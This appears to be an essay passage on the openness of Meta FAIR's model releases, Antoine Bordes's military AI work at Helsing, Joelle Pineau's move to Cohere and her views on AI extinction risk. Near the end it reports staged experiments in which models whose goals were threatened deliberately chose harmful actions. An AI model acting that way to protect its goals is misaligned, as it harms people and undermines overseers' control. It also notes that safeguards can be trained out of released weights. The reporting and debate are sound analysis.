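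Meta largely gave up on vetting with Llama 2. Zuckerberg offered it for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which it could refuse, and nobody was allowed to use Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model. The Verge's *Meta’s AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023) gives the threshold as 700 million daily users, but the licence counts monthly users. The Verge first credited the release to FAIR and later corrected this to Meta, so Llama 2's terms are better evidence of the company's policy than of the lab's.

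As Meta relaxed its licences, it disclosed less about its data. The LLaMA paper lists seven sources with the share of each, from 67% for a filtered crawl of the English-language web down to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mentions only a new mix of publicly available data. Legal risk was probably one reason. LLaMA's list included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and authors sued Meta over it the month Llama 2 came out. The looser licence helped start-ups, but the vaguer description of the data made Llama 2 less useful than LLaMA to researchers studying how training data shapes a model.

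Many people called all of these models open source anyway. Taylor and colleagues wrote that they "open source" Galactica, whose licence forbade commercial use. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) describes LLaMA as open source. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), however, notes that LLaMA's code had a true open-source licence while the models were for research only.

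### What Pineau, Bordes and Fergus thought of openness

Pineau made her fullest case for openness in a 2024 interview, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Connections Through Open Research*. She argued that researchers take more care over quality, safety and privacy when they know that outsiders will examine their work. Openness also helped FAIR hire and keep good people, she said, because scientists are used to building on one another's work and want to contribute in return. Outsiders also improved the models by finding flaws and faster ways to train them, and had made thousands of versions of Llama, some for languages that the original handled poorly.

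Pineau had also given fairness as a reason for releasing OPT. In the article that Martin reposted, she told MIT Technology Review that many people at the lab had worked in universities and knew that universities could not afford to build such models, so sharing one with researchers was "a no-brainer".

Pineau's business argument was that Meta lost little by publishing. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that Meta's products were valuable because billions of people used them, not because of "a secret sauce about AI". Meta could also still use whatever it had published.

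The point about recruitment is the best supported. LeCun had made the same argument when he was building the lab, and FAIR's staff were upset when Meta later tightened its publishing rules. The claim about quality is plausible but unproven, and Galactica fits it poorly, since its makers knew the public would examine the model and still released a demo that stayed online for three days. The business argument was good for a company that made its money from advertising, but it weakens once the company starts competing to sell access to its models.

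Pineau also accepted limits on openness. She told The Verge that FAIR was careful "when we don't know what the harm could be" and released such research to a smaller group first. She thought governments and the public, not only the labs, had to discuss how to handle the most capable models. She said Meta often released its research models but not necessarily the ones running in its products, because releasing those could expose it to attacks. The distinction between research and product models is hard to apply to Llama 2, which, according to Confino, underlay Meta's own AI tools.

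Bordes and Fergus have been much less prominent on the subject. The OPT and Galactica papers both thank Bordes alongside Pineau, the first for supporting the project internally and the second for "leadership support, and belief in this project". He evidently backed two of the lab's most open releases, but the acknowledgements don't show what he thought of their terms. Fergus's statements when he took over FAIR were about long-term research and didn't address how the lab should release it.

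### Two objections

The more serious objection is that nobody can recall weights once they are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user or fix a fault, but Meta could do neither for a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. Fortune (2024) describes critics' concern about the technology "falling into the wrong hands". That concern grew the same year with reports that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an early Llama model, which Meta said broke its terms.

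Defenders of openness reply that outside researchers find faults that a company would miss, and that the extra danger is small if a malicious user could get similar help elsewhere. This argument is fairly convincing for the models of 2022 and 2023, because they were weak by later standards and most of the information a criminal could get from them was already on the internet. But it depends on how capable the model is, so defenders have to make the case again for each release.

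Pineau's compromise of releasing to a smaller group first does not reliably keep model weights under a lab's control. It worked for OPT-175B, which few people had the hardware to run. But LLaMA was small enough to be widely useful, and it took only one recipient to leak it. A lab that wants to keep control while outsiders test a model has to keep the weights on its own machines.

The other objection is that Llama is not open source, though Meta calls it that. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands called the label misleading. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, argues in *The deceptive fantasy behind Llama 2 and other open source AI* that models like it don't come close to being open. She lists what open-source software stood for in the 1990s: transparency, documentation, source code that people can tinker with, and licences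 that allow wide use without charge.

Pineau replied, in her interview with The Verge, that existing licences suit AI models badly. A language model is trained on huge amounts of other people's text, so its users could be liable if it reproduces something under copyright, and ordinary software licences offer them little protection. "I think we should evolve the current user licenses," she said, but she deferred to lawyers on the details. Stefano Maffulli, who ran the OSI, partly agreed. He said licences needed rethinking to deal with copyright and permissions in AI, as long as they kept many of the principles of open source.

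This explains why Meta might want a new kind of licence, but not why it needed these restrictions. The 700-million-user threshold and the ban on improving rival models protect Meta from competitors, but they don't protect anyone from copyright claims. Fortune reported in December 2024 that Llama still fell short of the OSI's later definition of open-source AI, and heise's *FAIR* gives the missing information about training data as one of the reasons. The critics are right about the label, and "open weights" describes Llama accurately, but the practical difference was small for most developers, who will never have 700 million users.

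### Release practice in 2026

FAIR became less free to publish in the autumn of 2025. According to The Information, Meta began to require an additional review before the lab could publish research, and pushed it to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing work that could help competitors. Some staff saw this as a new restriction. It bothered LeCun so much that in September he talked to colleagues about whether he should quit. In a statement quoted by heise, a Meta spokesman denied that the company had stopped anyone from publishing. Both accounts can be true, since a review can delay or discourage papers without banning them. It is unclear whether the review still applies in late 2026, but FAIR's researchers, including Fergus, still publish.

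Meta kept the first Muse models, the successors to Llama, closed. In August 2026 it released the weights of a small one, Muse Glimmer, which can run on a single computer. Dent (2026) puts "open source" in quotation marks in the title *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much larger model for programming and other long tasks. It is the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the release as a conditional change of policy.

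Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. This appears to repeat the Llama 2 approach. The model has 816 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the largest Llama 2, but uses only 42 billion at a time, and two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it together.

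Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and says the model met the company's thresholds for the most severe risks. But people who have a model's weights can train it further, which can remove safeguards. Meta released the model with tools for this retraining, which most developers want to do for harmless reasons. The safety training will therefore do more to stop casual misuse than misuse by a determined and skilled user. This limitation matters more for a model that can carry out long programming tasks by itself than it did for LLaMA.

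Pineau joined Cohere as chief AI officer in August 2025. Cohere makes its money by selling language models to companies, so her old argument that a company loses little by giving its models away is much harder to make there. The month she joined, Cohere published the weights of one of its models, Command A Reasoning, for non-commercial use, but required businesses to buy a licence. These terms are closer to OPT's than to Llama 2's. Cohere must have finished the model before she could have had much influence on it, so the release reflects the company's existing practice.

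## Bordes at Helsing, Pineau at Cohere, and their views on AI risk

Bordes left Meta for military work more than two years before Pineau went to Cohere. Helsing announced his move on 15 March 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Executive Joins European Defense Startup to Develop AI* (2023) carries the same date, though some accounts put the move in 2024. He became vice president for artificial intelligence, in charge of the company's AI researchers and engineers. Resilience Media and Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* call him chief scientist, a title he had by June 2026. It is unclear when he got it, because his 2025 AI-Pulse biography still gives the old one.

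The war in Ukraine was "a big driver", he said in Bloomberg's *Former Meta AI Executive Bordes Joins European Defense Tech Firm* (2023), adding: "We shouldn't take for granted that democracies are here to stay." Three months into the job he told Le Monde that he was ten times more motivated if his skills could help to defend France and Europe. He also wanted to create a European champion in defence AI. (The article is among the documents in DRSD's *Épreuves de sélection des inspecteurs de sécurité de la défense* (2024), an entrance exam for French defence security inspectors.)

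In June 2026 Bordes spoke to first-year students at École Polytechnique, a French engineering school with military status. According to École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military* (2026), he called the switch from Meta "a huge leap" and said military issues had seemed very distant to him. He had some earlier connection to the field, though, since the French armament agency had given his doctoral thesis a prize.

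### What Helsing's AI does

Helsing started in Berlin in 2021 with €100 million from Prima Materia, the investment firm of Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek. By June 2023 it had 220 employees, 150 of them engineers. Its early business was software for equipment that armies already owned or had ordered. Modern ships, aircraft and vehicles carry so many sensors that their crews face a "wall of data" in combat. Helsing's software sorts this data and works out how to respond.

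The clearest example in the Le Monde article is a contract for 15 German Eurofighters, which will suppress enemy air defences. From 2028, onboard software is supposed to analyse radar signals and generate countermeasures within milliseconds. Helsing also said it could shorten the time between spotting a target and firing artillery, which would save ammunition and protect gun crews from return fire. The head of an arms company told Le Monde that Helsing promoted itself heavily and that its software was only one ingredient in a recipe.

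Helsing has since become more directly involved in weapons. Bordes told the students that the company was proud to have helped Ukraine with its drones. Gundbert Scherf, a co-founder, told Ukrinform about "autonomous mass", his term for simple hardware that can be mass-produced and relies on software for the difficult part. In November 2026, Business AM's *Helsing développe son propre système d'IA destiné à la désignation d'objectifs militaires* reported that Helsing was developing its own AI system for designating military targets, to make Europe less dependent on the United States. Scherf had already called targeting "the absolute core domain in modern defence", according to Resilience Media. He wants Europe to find targets from space in almost real time and pass them to its forces on the ground.

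This means that Helsing's AI will do more of the work just before a decision to fire, but not that the software makes the decision.

### Bordes's case for "ethical military-grade AI"

Bordes used this phrase when he joined Helsing, calling it a challenge that "we as open societies must master". He doesn't seem to have set out the argument formally, but his statements from 2023 and 2026 fit together roughly like this:

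1. Democracies can't take their survival for granted, as the war in Ukraine shows.
2. Other powers are developing military AI whatever Europe does. "Europe is not an island," he told the students.
3. Europe can't depend on countries that don't share its values, so it has to build the technology itself.
4. Engineers can design it so that people stay in charge. AI may process data, compare and deduce, but the decision to open fire "must remain in human hands". An interface can set limits and require several military experts to approve a decision.
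5. Engineers who want to protect democracy should therefore help to build it, and make it as reliable and secure as possible.

The points about Ukraine and rival powers are hard to dispute. The argument for self-reliance is slightly odder, because the country Helsing most wants Europe to depend on less is the United States, an ally. Presumably the worry is that the United States might become unreliable, which is reasonable but different from a clash of values.

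All of that supports building military AI, but whether the result is ethical depends on human control and on who is responsible for what. Bordes says engineers are responsible for their technology and soldiers for strategy on the battlefield, while Helsing's staff "are not the decision-makers". When a student raised the fear of being on the wrong side of history, he replied that he would be delighted if nobody ever used Helsing's autonomous systems, but that "If you're not at the table, you're on the menu." He also said that Helsing develops its technology with France, Germany and the United Kingdom, trusts them and their allies, and reserves the right to choose which countries it works with.

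This division is too simple, because a company has already made some of the decisions by choosing its customers and designing the screen on which an officer approves a strike.

### Will the human stay in control?

The usual moral objection to autonomous weapons is to letting a machine trigger the shot, which is narrower than Bordes's critics might expect. In a Le Monde interview on the Belgian website of Amnesty International (2026), the interviewee argues that this crosses a moral red line, and that researchers in the ethics of war are moving towards a consensus that such weapons violate the principles of just war. The interviewee accepts many other autonomous functions in weapons, such as navigation and terrain recognition, as well as AI that suggests strategies, and says that some autonomous functions make civilians safer.

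Bordes and these researchers agree on where to draw the line, but there are good reasons to doubt that it will hold in a war.

Human approval can become a formality. Helsing warns that how well a person can scrutinise an AI system depends on mental workload, fatigue, the design of the interface and how reliable the system seems. An officer who has seen the software pick the right target a hundred times will probably not look hard at the next one. Requiring several people to approve, as Bordes suggests, guards against one tired operator but helps less if they all trust the machine. It also takes time, which much of Helsing's software is meant to save. The Eurofighter system is an extreme case because it acts in milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve, although it protects the aircraft from radar and does not choose whom to kill.

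Competition is the other reason. If Europe has to build military AI because its rivals are building it, as Bordes argues, then it has the same reason to remove the human when a rival does so to react faster. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), published the same week as École Polytechnique's account of his talk, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test two years earlier in which fully autonomous drones had orders to destroy anything in a given area. That test crossed Bordes's line, apparently in the war that brought him to Helsing.

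An older objection is that robots, unlike soldiers, can't refuse a ruler's orders. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) recalls the philosopher Hannah Arendt's 1970 warning that an army of robots could let one man destroy anyone at the press of a button. Arendt thought that power rests on people acting together, so even a tyrant needs soldiers willing to obey. The objection applies to democracies too, because a government that dismantles democracy would inherit the weapons its predecessors bought to defend it.

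Bordes has answered only part of this. When a student asked him whether an army without humans was possible, he said it was "difficult to imagine fighter jets piloted solely by AI". He expects mixed fleets with more aircraft and fewer pilots, who would intervene "only when necessary". This forecast doesn't guarantee human control, and a pilot who intervenes only when necessary has less control than one who approves every shot. Bordes makes a good case for European military AI, but his case that it will stay under human control needs binding rules, ideally ones that Europe's rivals also accept, and Helsing can't supply those.

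### Pineau's job at Cohere

Pineau made a smaller change when Toronto-based Cohere hired her as its chief AI officer in August 2025. Hemmadi, in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*, places the appointment amid fierce competition between technology firms for top scientists. Zeff (2025) reports in *Cohere hires long-time Meta research head Joelle Pineau* that Cohere's backers had put in roughly $1 billion, but its models had fallen behind the best and its business had not grown as much as its competitors' had.

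The University of Ottawa's *Joëlle Pineau* describes Pineau as leading work to make Cohere's software more traceable and secure for companies and public bodies. TIME's *Joëlle Pineau* (2026) credits her with helping to present North, Cohere's main business product, as a more open and transparent alternative to the big American labs. TIME also reports that some of Cohere's most powerful models are now open source, including the largest, Command A+. If that is accurate, Cohere has loosened its licensing terms since the month she joined, when businesses still had to buy a licence.

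In April 2026 Cohere announced that it would combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The two signed the agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval. According to Cohere, the combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and more than 1,000 employees, about as many as FAIR had when Pineau left. The company will keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. It is unclear whether that centre will report to Pineau.

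The agreement does fit the case she makes to customers. She told AFP that some of those outside the United States "are afraid of just getting locked out of US tech solutions" (*Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*, The Star, 2026). Bordes and Pineau are thus both working to reduce dependence on American technology, Bordes for European armies and Pineau for businesses and governments.

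### Pineau on extinction, misuse and present harms

Of the three people who have run FAIR since 2020, only Pineau has said much in public about AI catastrophe. Bordes's known remarks on risk concern military use. Neither he nor Fergus appears to have taken a public position on extinction, and LeCun's outspoken scepticism doesn't show what either of them thinks.

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, Pineau called the conversation about this risk "unhinged", according to Heikkilä (2023) in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. She argued that a rational discussion of risk multiplies the probability of an outcome by its cost, and that people worried about extinction had "essentially put an infinite cost on that outcome". Any probability above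 zero then gives an infinite result, so extinction outweighs every other problem however unlikely it is. She said this "takes the oxygen out of the room", and she wanted more attention for the harm that AI was already doing.

Heikkilä also writes that Pineau and LeCun suspected that people who warned of doom wanted to influence AI laws, though the quotation about OpenAI "slamming the door" behind it comes only from LeCun.

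Her arithmetic is correct, but it refutes only people who treat the loss as infinite, and people can worry about extinction without doing that. Killing everyone alive would mean about eight billion deaths. At a probability of 10% the expected loss is 800 million lives, and at one in ten thousand it is still 800,000. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. The disagreement is therefore about the probability, and Pineau gave no figure. A better objection would have been that nobody knows how to estimate it, since there is no record of past cases to count.

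She was more cautious about misuse even then, and supported limited releases of risky research.

Her next clear statements on the subject came in the AFP interview of May 2026. She dismissed theorising about AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a distraction and cited Cohere's slogan, "ROI over AGI", where ROI means return on investment. She complained that some people had "essentially made people scared of AI" instead of trying to understand the real risks, which she listed as disruption to work, data privacy and infrastructure security. She called people's fears for their jobs "completely legitimate". She also said that any developer, not only a Chinese one, could slip malicious code into AI-generated software, so users should take the same precautions with every model.

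Her interviews that year also covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and dependence on a single provider. Early in 2026 she discussed OpenClaw on a Masters of Scale podcast. OpenClaw is an agent that answers email, books flights and updates its own source code, and it needs full access to the user's computer and accounts. In June the US government forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Days later Pineau said on the podcast AI Inside that this was a wake-up call for everyone who relied on one supplier. In August she told TIME that no one can build a resilient business on a service that may be "shut off without you having any control".

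Pineau's position on extinction risk hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. She still thinks talk of it distracts from real problems, though she puts it more mildly. She used to speak of "current harms" in general terms but now lists specific ones, which closely match the concerns of Cohere's customers in finance, health care and government.

Pineau already held these opinions at Meta, and she joined a company whose leaders shared them. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023) quotes Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, saying in April 2023 that he feared real concerns would "get washed out by concerns informed by science fiction". Another co-founder, Nick Frosst, considers much of the discussion of existential risk unrealistic (CIFAR, 2026). The view also suited both of her employers. Meta was promoting open models in 2023, and Cohere, which is behind in the race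 for the most capable models, gains little from talk of superintelligence. These interests are as good a reason for suspicion as the motives that she and LeCun saw in others, though they don't make her wrong.

### The reply from Bengio, Hinton and others

Yoshua Bengio, in whose lab Bordes once worked, also appeals to decision theory but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argues that nobody has shown the danger to be negligible, and that under such uncertainty rational decision-making leads to the precautionary principle. His argument works even if the disaster would not be infinitely bad, provided the precautions do much less harm than the disaster would. Pineau has a partial answer, because she thinks the warnings themselves do harm by drawing attention away from other problems.

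Bengio doesn't accept that people have to choose between working on present problems and future dangers. He told Global News that work on future dangers has to start early because society takes time to adapt, through legislation or international treaties. Pineau's objection about crowding out is weaker because she offers no evidence that attention to extinction has reduced the effort spent on privacy or jobs.

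Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, estimates a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next thirty years, according to the Ethics Centre. Pineau could fairly say that this figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is the kind of finite number her own method requires.

Loss of control has also become harder to call hypothetical. The Ethics Centre describes Anthropic's experiments on models from several leading labs, in which a model whose goal was threatened sometimes deliberately chose a harmful action. Anthropic concluded that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". These situations were staged, and misbehaving in a test is very different from being able to wipe out humanity. Still, this is close to a problem Pineau already takes seriously at Cohere, where she has to make sure that an agent doesn't take an action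 it shouldn't. She disagrees with Bengio and Hinton mostly about how much worse that problem will get as models become more capable.

Some researchers want to go much further than precaution. According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that countries should prevent superintelligent AI altogether and should not wait for more evidence that the risk is imminent. He rejected the argument that China will build it if the United States doesn't, saying that very few companies make the advanced chips it would need, so governments could cut off the supply. Bordes makes a similar inevitability argument about weapons, but Krueger's answer works less well there because the AI in a drone can run on much more ordinary chips.

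Pineau regards a provider's power to switch off a model as a danger to its customers, which is a reasonable concern for a hospital or bank that relies on one. But people who fear losing control of AI see that power as one of the few safeguards available, and it disappears when customers run the model on their own machines.
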